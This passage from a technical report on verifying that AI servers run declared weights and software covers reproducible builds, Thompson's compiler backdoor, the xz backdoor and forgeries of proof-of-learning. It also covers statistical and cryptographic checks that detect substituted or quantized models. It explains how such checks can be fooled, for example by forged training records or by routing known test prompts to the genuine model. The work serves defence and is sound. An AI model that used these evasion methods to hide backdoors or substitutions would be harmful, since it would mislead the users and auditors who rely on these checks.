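Protecting the integrity and freshness of memory would remove the cause of DDRop. The original version of SGX did this with a tree of checks over its memory, similar to a Merkle tree, with the root stored inside the processor. Stale data failed the check because it no longer matched the tree. But that version protected only a small amount of memory, and an AI server may have terabytes.

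The overhead grows with the size of the tree. One terabyte contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, so a tree with eight branches at each node needs 12 levels. In the worst case, the processor would have to check a dozen extra values for each block it read, though it could avoid most of this work by keeping recently used parts of the tree on the chip. Intel's cryptographic integrity mode adds less overhead because it detects altered data but not stale data. The mode is worth turning on against attacks like Battering RAM, but DDRop has shown that its protection is limited.

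Weights are easier to protect than other data because they don't change while the model runs. A chip could check them against a hash tree that it never has to update. But DDRop attacked the records that identify the program, so protecting only the weights would still let an attacker forge the attestation report.

Physical inspection can provide some of the protection that the hardware lacks. An inspector could record the identity of every approved machine, open it to look for interposers, then seal it. A verifier would accept reports only from the recorded machines, so a key stolen from any other server would be useless. Occasional visits wouldn't be enough, because DDRop's interposer takes only minutes to install and runs at full memory speed, so a slowdown wouldn't reveal it. The inspector would need tamper-evident seals or continuous cameras, and would have to inspect the machines before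 anyone extracted their keys.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest requiring matching reports from several vendors' hardware. This defends well against a flaw in one vendor's design, such as the one behind Mior, but much less well against interposers, because Intel and AMD left out the same protection. TEE.fail and DDRop affect both companies' chips, so the two vendors' failures are not independent. If they were, and each vendor had a one in ten chance of failing, both would fail one time in a hundred. But if a shared weakness defeats both one time in twenty, adding a second vendor can't bring the risk below one in twenty.

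## Reproducible builds of the software and of the weights

An attestation report gives a verifier the digest of the program that serves a model, which by itself shows only whether the program has changed. To learn what the program does, an outsider has to read its source code, which a compiler translates into machine instructions, and confirm that the attested program came from that code. A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and build instructions always produce the same program, bit for bit.

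The outsider downloads the published source and a list of the exact tool versions, builds the whole machine image, including the kernel and the serving program, and calculates the launch digest that the processor should report for it. If this matches the digest in the processor's signed report, the operator loaded the software whose source the outsider has read, and could not have added an instruction without also putting it in that source.

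A build that almost matches is useless for this purpose, because a single different byte gives an unrelated digest. If an image contains 100 software packages, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of building identically, the whole image will match only about 37 per cent of the time.

### Why two builds differ

Most differences between two builds of the same source are harmless, and they come from a few familiar causes.

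| Cause | What happens | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The build stores the current time in the program or archive | Tools read a fixed date from a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, normally the date of the last change to the source |
| Paths | The compiler records the folder it ran in | Build in a fixed folder, or have the compiler replace the path |
| File order | The file system lists a folder's files in no particular order, and the build packs them that way | Sort the names first |
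| Parallelism | Several tasks run at once and write their results as they finish | Collect the results and write them in a fixed order |
| Embedded signatures | The publisher signs the program with a private key that outsiders don't have | Keep the signature in a separate file, or leave it out of the comparison |

A free tool called diffoscope unpacks two builds layer by layer and shows where they differ, which makes most causes of a mismatch easy to find. A distributor can still break reproducibility by modifying the program after the publisher builds it. Reproducible Builds (2025), the project that coordinates much of this effort, reported in October that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal.

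### How much software builds reproducibly

The largest test so far covers Nixpkgs, a collection of about 100,000 free software packages. For *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of the collection, dating from 2017 to 2023, and compared each result with the Nixpkgs project's original build.

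Over 99 per cent of the packages in the Nixpkgs snapshots still built. The share that matched bit for bit ranged from 69 to 91 per cent across the snapshots and tended to rise. More than 114,000 builds, about 16 per cent of the total, did not match. Embedded dates caused about 15 per cent of these mismatches, even though Nixpkgs sets SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH automatically, so some programs evidently ignore it.

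The newest snapshot dates from April 2023, so the 91 per cent figure is more than three years old. Nixpkgs itself has monitored only the packages in two installation images, where the rate is above 95 per cent. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a newer system, Lila, that spreads the monitoring of Nix packages among many participants.

For Debian, a widely used version of Linux, Malka and colleagues cite a reproducibility rate of more than 95 per cent but don't say how many packages it covers. Debian has over 30,000 source packages, so about 1,500 could still fail. The rate also depends on the test. Debian's long-running tests build each package twice under different conditions, which finds careless builds but doesn't check the files that users download. A newer service, reproduce.debian.net, tries to rebuild the official packages themselves, according to Reproducible Builds (2026). This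 is a better security test because it could expose a tampered official package.

Designers can still build a reproducible AI server despite these rates, since they can choose a few packages that build identically and fix or drop the rest. Several independent groups can then rebuild the image, and users can accept a digest only if the groups agree on it. If an attacker tampers with one group's build, the mismatch with the other groups' digests will reveal it.

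This defence fails if all the groups use the same compromised tools. In the Nixpkgs study, each rebuild downloaded a prebuilt compiler and other prebuilt tools from the project's official store. If that compiler had contained a backdoor, the rebuilt packages could have contained it too, and they would still have matched the originals.

### Thompson's compiler backdoor

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an attack of this kind in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He credited the idea to an earlier Air Force security review of an operating system called Multics. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need an existing compiler to build each new version. Thompson's attack passes a backdoor from one version to the next:

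1. The attacker edits the compiler's source so that, whenever the compiler recognises the source of the login program, it adds a secret password to the program it produces.
2. The attacker adds a second rule. Whenever the compiler recognises its own source, it adds both rules to the new compiler.
3. The attacker builds and installs this altered compiler, then restores the original source.

The source is now clean, but the installed compiler still follows both rules. Anyone who uses it to build a compiler from the clean source gets another infected compiler. The second rule has to insert a copy of itself, which is possible because one can write a program that prints its own complete text.

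Nobody can find this backdoor by reading the source. Ordinary reproducible builds don't reveal it either, because everyone who starts with the infected compiler gets the same infected program. On an AI server, such a compiler could detect the code that hashes the weights and change it to always output the reference digest.

### Compiling the compiler twice

David A. Wheeler worked out a test for this attack in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) and developed it further in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010). It needs a second compiler of independent origin. If A is the suspect compiler, S its source and T the second compiler, the simplest version works as follows:

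1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the build isn't reproducible or S is the wrong source, and the tester has to fix that first.
2. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B. Its machine instructions will differ from A's because T translates differently, but B should behave as S specifies.
3. Compile S with B to get another compiler, C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

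If A has not been tampered with, A and B are both faithful translations of S. They contain different instructions but do the same thing, so they compile S into the same bits, and C equals A. If A contains Thompson's rules, C differs from A because neither T nor B contains those rules, so C lacks them.

If an earlier version of the compiler produced A, the tester uses that version's source in step 2 and S in step 3.

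The test rests on several assumptions. T must not contain a backdoor that affects how it compiles S, although it can be slow or have unrelated faults. S must not rely on anything its programming language leaves open, because even compilers without backdoors may then translate it into programs that behave differently. Compilation must be reproducible. The machine running the test and the program making the comparison must also be free of tampering.

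An attacker who had infected both compilers could pass the test only if T's backdoor led to exactly the same bits as A's. The tester can make this harder by repeating the process with several unrelated compilers.

Wheeler proved formally that the method works under its assumptions. He also tried it on four compilers, including GCC, which builds much of the world's free software. The method detected the one he knew was infected, a small Lisp compiler. A compiler that passes the test matches its source, but people still have to read the source to find out whether it is safe.

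### Building everything from a tiny program

Another defence is to start with a program small enough for a person to check every byte, then build everything else from source. In 2023, developers of Guix, a package manager similar to Nix, announced that they had done this for more than 22,000 packages. They started with a 357-byte program that turns hexadecimal digits into machine code.

This program builds a slightly more capable one, and the process continues until it produces a simple compiler for C, a common programming language. That compiler builds an old version of GCC, which is used to build later versions, ending with a modern one. Each stage has readable source, so an attacker has no large ready-made compiler in which to hide a backdoor.

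The build still relied on an existing Linux kernel and a ready-made program of about 25 megabytes that ran the build steps. A compromised copy of either could have interfered with the build. The live-bootstrap project (covered in Reproducible Builds, August 2025) aims to build a complete working system from a minimal starting point, though the builder still has to trust the processor.

Starting from 357 bytes would be excessive for most AI operators. They can use a compiler that others have built this way and check its digest, since the results are reproducible.

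### What a rebuild of xz would have missed

A reproducible build lets people check that a program was built from its stated source, so it offers no protection if the source is malicious. In 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on nearly every Linux system. Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer and had become a co-maintainer.

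The backdoor came in two parts. The malicious code was hidden in compressed test files in the project's public repository. The modified build script that extracted this code and added it to the finished software library was only in the release archives that Linux distributors download. On some systems, the library then let the attacker in through the remote-login service. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

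Anyone who rebuilt the library from the release archive would have got the same backdoor, bit for bit. The distributors' computers built the source correctly, but the source was malicious. By contrast, the SolarWinds attackers inserted their code during the build, so a clean rebuild from the company's source would have produced a different program. Outsiders couldn't have checked this because the source was private.

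Building xz from the public repository would have produced a different library, because the repository lacked the modified script. Distributors rarely made this comparison, partly because release archives often contain generated scripts that are legitimately missing from the repository. Jia Tan could have avoided the mismatch by adding the script to the repository, where other developers would have been more likely to notice it.

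An auditor of an AI server should build from an identified version of a public repository rather than an archive the operator supplies. Someone independent also has to review the changes. The xz backdoor was hidden in files presented as test data, so the review has to cover every file the build can read.

### The closed parts of an AI server

Outsiders can rebuild only software whose source they have. For an AI server, that can include Linux, the machine-learning library PyTorch and serving programs such as vLLM. NVIDIA has published source for the part of its GPU driver that runs inside the Linux kernel, but much of the remaining work happens in closed libraries and in firmware on the GPU. The main processor also runs closed microcode.

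Two of NVIDIA's closed components affect nearly every calculation. One is cuBLAS, a library that multiplies matrices, which is most of what a language model does. The other is the last stage of NVIDIA's compiler, which produces the instructions that the GPU executes. Wheeler's test can't check that compiler because the test requires the compiler's source code.

An outsider can check whether the operator has changed the closed components by comparing their digests with NVIDIA's signed lists. But outsiders know what the components do only from what NVIDIA says and what researchers can work out by studying the compiled files. This is a smaller risk than a closed serving program if the operator is the main suspect, but a serious weakness if the suspect is NVIDIA or a government that could compel it.

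Developers can replace some of the closed software. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS throughout with DeepGEMM, its own publicly released library. DeepSeek wanted numerically consistent results, but the change also lets outsiders read the code that multiplies the matrices. GPU firmware is much harder to replace, because NVIDIA's chips accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

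### Training as a build

Weights are also the output of a program, so in principle somebody could rebuild them from the training data, the training code, the random seed and the order of operations. A matching rebuild would confirm that the developer had used the declared data and hadn't altered the weights afterwards. It wouldn't rule out harmful training data, because the rebuild would use the same data.

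Rebuilding a large model means paying for its training again. Even then, the weights will probably differ, because computers round after each addition, and parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. Each training step starts from the weights left by the last one, so these differences grow.

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) repeated the training of ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, using the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The new weights were about 96 per cent as far from the originals as the weights of an independently trained model were. PyTorch's settings for repeatable calculations reduced this figure to 57 per cent, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

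Some developers, including the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, publish their weights, data and training code. Even so, *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) concludes that outsiders currently have no practical way to verify that published weights came from the published data and training process. A model developer who cheats is therefore at much less risk of exposure than a software publisher, who can be caught by anyone who rebuilds the program.

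### Proofs of learning and their forgeries

Jia and colleagues couldn't reproduce a whole run, but they could repeat a single step almost perfectly. They proposed that the trainer save the weights at regular intervals and record which data it used at each step. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the training up to the next save, and accepts that part of the record if the result is close enough to the saved weights. To save computation, the verifier checks only the intervals where the weights changed most, on the theory that forged records contain suspicious jumps.

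"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" reports tests on ResNet-20 and on ResNet-50, which has about 23 million weights, with 78,000 steps in each run. The paper argues that forging a training record would take at least as much computation as training the model honestly.

Zhang and colleagues found a way to forge the proof with less computation. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) explain in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that the forger starts with the finished weights, picks a false starting point and places false checkpoints along a line between the two, close enough together that each falls within the verifier's tolerance of the last. The forger then alters the training data so that training hardly moves the weights. When the verifier repeats a section of the training, the result is close enough to the next false checkpoint to pass.

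This attack needed lenient settings, such as 100 training steps between checkpoints, and a verifier can insist on stricter ones. Fang and colleagues, several of whom had helped design the original method, then found attacks that worked under any settings and took a fraction of the computation. Because the verifier checks only the largest changes, a forger can steer it towards steps that will pass. Checking every step prevents this, but a forger can still exploit the tolerance for rounding differences. They concluded that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of how neural networks train.

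*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) focuses on whether the trainer used the declared data. In its *proof-of-training-data* protocol, the trainer commits to a random seed in advance, so it can't search for one that makes a forgery work. The verifier also relies on temporary overfitting, the tendency of a model to predict a passage unusually well just after training on it. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data the trainer claims to have just used, the training record is probably false.

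Their main tests used the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model. The method caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. But Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, point out that it works only for supervised learning and that temporary overfitting may not always occur. Statistical checks can also miss a few added training examples, which can be enough to plant a backdoor.

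*PoTS* (2025) describes how an auditor can check a model during training by testing how sensitive its final layer is to small disturbances. Checking a training step is three times as fast as running it. In tests with backdoor triggers in up to 10 per cent of the data, the method made the attacks much less successful but did not rule them out.

### Recording how the computer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues remove the tolerance. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs' results first appear in the lowest bits, so rounding usually erases them. Rounding fails when a value lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one GPU may round it up and another down.

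The trainer therefore records the direction of rounding for values near a halfway point. An auditor who repeats the training on a different type of GPU uses the recorded direction for those values. Both then get the same bits, so the auditor can compare digests instead of measuring distances.

The method gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU, both in training ResNet-50 and in fine-tuning the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values in each step.

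Storage is the main obstacle to using the method on large models. For GPT-2, the rounding records took at least 18 megabytes for each step of 512 tokens. At that rate, training even this small model on 400 billion tokens would generate about 14 petabytes of records.

If the auditor gets different weights, the two sides can find the error without a third party repeating the whole run. Each side puts digests of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree. They compare roots, then follow the mismatch down the tree to the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes 17 rounds for 80,000 checkpoints. The third party then repeats only the disputed section to see who is right.

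The method catches a cheating trainer if at least one auditor is honest and repeats the run. The auditor needs access to the data and the weights, which a commercial developer may refuse to give. A dishonest trainer could also choose rounding directions that favour the model it wants. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would affect too few values to insert a backdoor of the trainer's choice, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

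Cryptographic proofs can avoid the need to trust an auditor, but they are far slower. Srivastava and colleagues compare their method with a zero-knowledge proof that took 22 minutes for one step on 16 images with a 10-million-weight network. Their method took six seconds for a similar task.

In *Verde* (2025), Arun and colleagues extended the search for errors. A client pays two or more companies to each run the whole job, and can get the right answer if at least one is honest. If the companies disagree, they narrow the dispute to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, which a referee can repeat with little computation. All the companies use a library called RepOps, which performs calculations in the same order on every type of hardware, so *Verde* doesn't require rounding records.

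### The largest run that outsiders can replay

The company Gensyn used RepOps to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. The training run appears to be the largest public one, as of October 2026, designed so that outsiders can repeat every step exactly. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that the run used 400 billion tokens and 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs and took 29.5 days.

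Much of the work resembled making a software build reproducible. RepOps adds numbers in a fixed order and makes all hardware treat extremely small numbers as zero. It calculates each random number from the seed and a position, so the result is the same on any processor. Gensyn also made the order of the data independent of the number of GPUs. A single computer can therefore repeat, one part at a time, what 48 GPUs did together.

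Gensyn published the data, the training code, a digest for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and compare digests. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, repeating a typical step would take about 15 minutes on one H100, and the whole run about 2.4 years. They propose dividing the 80,957 steps among many volunteers.

Donaghy and colleagues claim that the run's final digest "definitively proves" that Gensyn trained the model as declared. That would be true only after honest auditors had repeated every step, and they report no such completed audit. Spot checks would give much less assurance. If Gensyn had secretly changed one step, auditors who checked a random 1 per cent of the steps would have had a 99 per cent chance of missing it. Gensyn restarted the run several times from earlier checkpoints and compared the digests of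 the repeated steps, but this was an internal check.

RepOps is also proprietary, and if it contained a backdoor, every auditor who relied on it could reproduce the backdoor's effects and get matching digests, as can people who build software with the same infected compiler. An independent program that performed the same operations in the same order would be a much better check, for the same reason that Wheeler's test uses a second compiler.

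Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducible training takes about five times as much computing time as ordinary training. This seems low, because they compare 8-bit calculations in RepOps with 16-bit calculations in PyTorch. When both use 16-bit numbers, the gap is almost ninefold. Their comparison also leaves out the time spent hashing each step. With hashing included, as in the real run, even the 8-bit version was 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. Because of the extra computing time, Gensyn trained its model on a tenth as much text as the developers of the similar-sized OLMo 2 1B, which has a better average score on standard tests.

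The method is also far from proven on large models. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 (2024), which has 405 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying weights by tokens gives a rough measure of computation, and by that measure Llama's training run used more than 9,000 times as much as Open-1B's.

Repeating a calculation on the same kind of hardware is much easier than reproducing it on every kind. DeepSeek designed its V4 training software to be *deterministic*, so that the same calculation on the same system gives the same bits, and reports little loss of speed. It did this partly to help engineers find faults by repeating a training problem exactly. An inspector with access to DeepSeek's data, code and type of GPU might be able to use the same software to replay chosen steps. Outsiders don't have that access, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes no independent replication.

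Developers usually train a language model further after this first stage, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from their scores. An exact replay has to reproduce those answers as well as the training steps. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the teams behind two open-source projects, SGLang and slime, have made this kind of training fully reproducible. The paper calls bit-exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem", which seems right for researchers who control their own hardware and software. The cost of replay and the lack of access to private data remain serious obstacles for an outsider checking a leading model.

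A developer also has to prepare for replay before training starts. Even an honest developer may be unable to show later how it produced its weights if it didn't keep the seed, the exact software, the order of the data and enough checkpoints.

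## Checking a model without trusted hardware

A user who can't get an attestation report, or doesn't trust the hardware behind it, can still look for evidence in the model's answers or in the calculation that produced them. The weakest method is to read a label the provider attaches to each answer, and the strongest is to check a mathematical proof of the whole calculation. The stronger methods generally need more computation and more help from the provider.

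### What a provider's label shows

In their study of OpenAI's system fingerprint, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to each of the six model names 11,600 times, in batches of 100, from one account between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They fixed the random seed and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero.

Every model name returned many different fingerprints. *gpt-4.1* returned 223, and the most common made up only 7.2 per cent of its answers. The most consistent, the dated snapshot *gpt-4o-2024-05-13*, still returned 37, and the most common made up 18.8 per cent of its answers.

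The requests stayed the same, so the variation must have come from OpenAI's side, but this doesn't prove the weights changed. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what goes into the fingerprint. The company is very unlikely to have trained 223 versions of one model in two months, but a large fleet of servers running slightly different software could easily produce this pattern.

The fingerprints carry some information. The undated name *gpt-4o* shared 121 of them with the August 2024 snapshot, or 94 per cent of the snapshot's total, which fits OpenAI's statement that the undated name pointed to that snapshot. But even a constant fingerprint would be weak evidence that the model was unchanged, because the provider can return any value. OpenAI has deprecated the field and left it out of its newer programming interface.

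### Statistical tests on the answers

A user can instead collect answers from the service and compare them with answers from a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn this into a formal test. They call the trusted copy's probability distribution over answers *P* and the service's *Q*, and write π for the distribution of prompts that the tester cares about. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt *x* and answer *y*:

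π(x)P(y | x) = π(x)Q(y | x)

The test starts from the hypothesis that both systems are equally likely to give any particular answer to the test prompts. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the tester has evidence that the systems differ. If it doesn't, they may still differ in ways the test is too weak to detect.

In the main simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia in five languages, with an average of ten answers to each prompt from each system. The test takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. It then calculates:

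(average agreement within *P*) + (average agreement within *Q*) − 2 × (average agreement between *P* and *Q*)

If the systems are the same, two answers from different systems should agree about as often as two answers from the same system, so the result should be close to zero. To find out how large the result can get by chance, the tester repeats the calculation many times with both sets of answers drawn from the trusted copy.

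With the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent, the test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4 per cent. More than half the time, it also detected a model that had received only 42 steps of extra training. It always detected when one model replaced another, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about three times in four. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

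Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models in summer 2024. They accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit weights as unaltered, and still found that 11 services differed from the weights Meta had released. Each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together.ai passed every test even though it had disclosed that it quantized models, so either the services tested weren't quantized or the test missed the quantization.

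Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the same kind of test detected quantization in smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, often close to the 5 per cent expected by chance. For larger models, a provider could defeat the test by using the quantized copy for only a fifth of requests. Gao and colleagues had found the test strong against 8-bit quantization, so its power seems to depend heavily on the model and the setup.

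Cai and colleagues tried several other checks:

- They trained classifiers to recognise a model's writing style. These could not distinguish the original models from 8-bit copies, with accuracy close to 50 per cent in every case.
- They compared scores on standard benchmarks. On one test of general knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2 per cent and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8 per cent.
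- They asked models to identify themselves. Models often knew their family name but not their size or precision, and a system prompt could usually make them claim to be a different model.

Log probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, were a much better signal. But four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 didn't return them at all.

A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some questions private, replacing them regularly, and sending them from varied accounts and locations so they look like normal traffic. If a service's answers change on the private questions but not on the public ones, the provider may be tuning its system to pass the public tests.

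Testers who don't have the weights can collect the reference answers from another service they trust. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses this approach to test relays, which resell access to other companies' models. It covers 16 models, including closed ones such as GPT and Claude, and also tries to estimate what share of requests a relay sends to a substitute model.

These tests detect only differences that show up on the chosen prompts. An altered model with a backdoor that responds to one secret phrase can pass any number of tests that don't include the phrase.

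### Why honest machines disagree

Someone who has the weights can also recompute the provider's answers, but an exact comparison usually fails even if the provider is honest. As in training, rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions, which varies with the GPU, the software and the number of other requests the server is handling. In the bfloat16 format, for example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

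These differences are tiny, but when two possible next tokens have almost the same score, they can lead two machines to pick different ones, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the token with the highest score, and produced 80 different answers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services running two small open models, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies.

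If the provider uses deterministic software, as DeepSeek does in training, a verifier with the same hardware and software can check that the results match exactly. But most providers use their own mixture of GPUs and software, so a verifier normally has to allow some difference.

### Recomputing with a tolerance

The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's complete answer into its own copy of the model and checks each token given the ones before it, so it can still check the later tokens if one differs from its own choice. This is also faster than generating a new answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

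In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider records the largest values in the final hidden layer, the last set of numbers the model computes before scoring the next token, and packs them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier recomputes these values and accepts the answer if they are close enough to the recorded ones. In the paper's tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

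*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a reasoning model on many independently owned, untrusted computers and using this method to check their work. Checking was up to 100 times as fast as generating the answers. Checking only a random sample could save more computing and still deter cheating, because the computers' owners didn't know which answers would be checked and lost their reward if they were caught.

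Karvonen and colleagues report that *TOPLOC*'s standard threshold is too loose to detect small changes such as quantization. When they set thresholds for each model, the same recorded values revealed 4-bit quantization within a few tokens. The original claim of perfect accuracy therefore depends on the changes tested and the threshold used.

Recorded values also can't show that the model generated the text. A provider could write an answer by some other means, run the correct model over it, and record values that match. Karvonen and colleagues address this with Token-DiFR, which checks the choice of each token.

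Many serving programs choose a token by giving every candidate a score, adding random noise multiplied by the temperature, and picking the highest total. The noise is generated from a seed, so a provider and a verifier using the same seed add the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token. In the experiments, they agreed on more than 98 per cent of tokens.

When the verifier and the provider choose different tokens, the verifier measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the total for its own. Suppose the verifier's totals are 12.31 for "cat" and 12.30 for "dog", and the provider chose "dog". The gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain, whereas a gap of 3 would be much more suspicious. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with gaps from machines known to be honest.

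Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Some providers also quantize the model's working memory of the conversation to 8 bits, and detecting this took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method worked less well on *Qwen3-30B-A3B* when the honest machines included different types of GPU. It couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or one simulated bug that affected 1 per cent of tokens, although a different way of combining the gaps helped.

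The verifier's tolerance has to cover any difference that rounding could produce on an honest provider's machine, so a dishonest provider can make small changes by choosing between tokens with almost equal scores. If it had two acceptable choices at 20 places in a 1,000-token answer, it could select from about a million versions, and a typical version would contain no more mismatches than an honestly generated answer might. But the provider doesn't choose where near-ties occur, so it would have limited control over the answer's content.

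As with files and training runs, spot checks can also miss rare changes.

Providers have to cooperate by revealing the seed and how they choose tokens. A user can avoid needing this cooperation by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the noise, but a dishonest provider could then run the correct model only for those requests. Without a shared seed, a verifier can still measure how likely the provider's tokens were on average. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that check by adjusting the temperature of a quantized model until its average matched the original's.

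A second method in the same paper, Activation-DiFR, compresses values from inside the model by multiplying them by a random matrix. It detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens and needed 25 to 75 per cent less data than *TOPLOC*. A provider running a quantized model could fake these values only by running the correct model as well, which would cost more than running the correct model alone. This should deter a company that wants to save money, but not one that is willing to pay to change the answers.

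Recomputation is good at catching accidental changes. In 2025, a bug made Anthropic's service avoid the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. It went unnoticed for weeks, and regularly recomputing a few thousand tokens would probably have revealed it much sooner. For a closed model, only the developer or an auditor with access to the weights can do these checks.

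### Checking a random path through the model

A verifier without the weights, or without enough computing power to use them, needs the provider to supply evidence. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose checking a small random part of each calculation:

1. After training, someone publishes the root of a Merkle tree built over the weights. This commits the provider to those weights.
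2. The provider answers a prompt and commits in the same way to the *trace*, the list of all the intermediate values, called activations, that the model computed.
3. The verifier sends a random challenge that selects a path from one output value back through the layers to the input.
4. The provider reveals the activations and weights needed to check each point on the path, with Merkle proofs that they match the commitments.
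5. The verifier recalculates each activation on the path from the ones that feed into it.

The calculation at each point is:

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the activation to check, the aᵢ are the activations that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the weights connecting them, and φ is a fixed function. The path has to run all the way to the input because two models can have very similar early layers, so a check at one random point could easily miss a substitution.

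This adds very little work. On Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof by a system called zkLLM took 388.3 seconds on the same computer. Verification took about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. However, the proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. It also reveals some of the weights, so a developer might not accept it for a secret model.

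The method is less secure than a full proof. In the main language-model experiment, Anchuri and colleagues compared the basic version of *Llama-2-7B* with the version trained for conversation, and found clear differences along the paths they tested. They also tried to forge traces by adjusting the activations step by step, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to accepting a forgery. But if a provider changes just one activation in a layer of 4,096, checking a single path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of detecting it. Checking 1,000 paths would raise this maximum to about 22 per cent, but would make the proof much larger.

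Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not secure against a provider that can choose any answer and forge any trace. The verifier also needs a tolerance, because a strict check would reject honest results that differ through rounding. The method is therefore best suited to catching a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, since each extra query gives the verifier another chance to detect it.

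### Two servers and a referee

The same paper describes a method, similar to Verde's, for settling disputes between two servers. Both servers run the model, and at least one must be honest. If their answers differ, the client narrows the dispute to one small operation and reruns that operation to see which server was wrong.

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the model's size. If each round halves the disputed part, a dispute over seven billion steps takes about 33 rounds. The client does very little computing but must pay for the model to run twice.

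As with Verde, both servers need software that performs the operations in the same order, or rounding differences could make two honest servers disagree. The servers must also be independent, because a company that secretly controlled both could make them give the same false answer.

### Proving the whole calculation

A cryptographic proof of inference covers every step and doesn't require an honest second server. First, someone computes a short commitment to the weights, which works like a digest. The provider then runs the model and creates a proof that the committed weights turn a particular input into a particular output. Finally, the verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output. In a *zero-knowledge* proof, the verifier learns nothing else about the weights.

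Checking can take far less work than repeating the calculation. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two large matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. The verifier can choose a random vector *r* and check whether:

A(Br) = Cr

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing *AB* in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million. If *C* is wrong, the check will almost certainly detect it, provided that the verifier picks the entries of *r* at random from a large enough set of numbers. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate versions of this idea, so that the verifier doesn't need to see the matrices.

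The parts of a model that aren't matrix multiplications are harder to prove. For models with one to two billion weights, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving training, spends 56 to 64 per cent of its proving time on softmax, which turns scores into proportions.

These systems use whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers. *Sable* (2026) specifies every rounding step, so there is only one correct output and the verifier doesn't need to allow for small numerical differences. But the proof applies only to that exact version of the model. If the developer tested a version that rounds differently, that version could behave slightly differently from the one in the proof.

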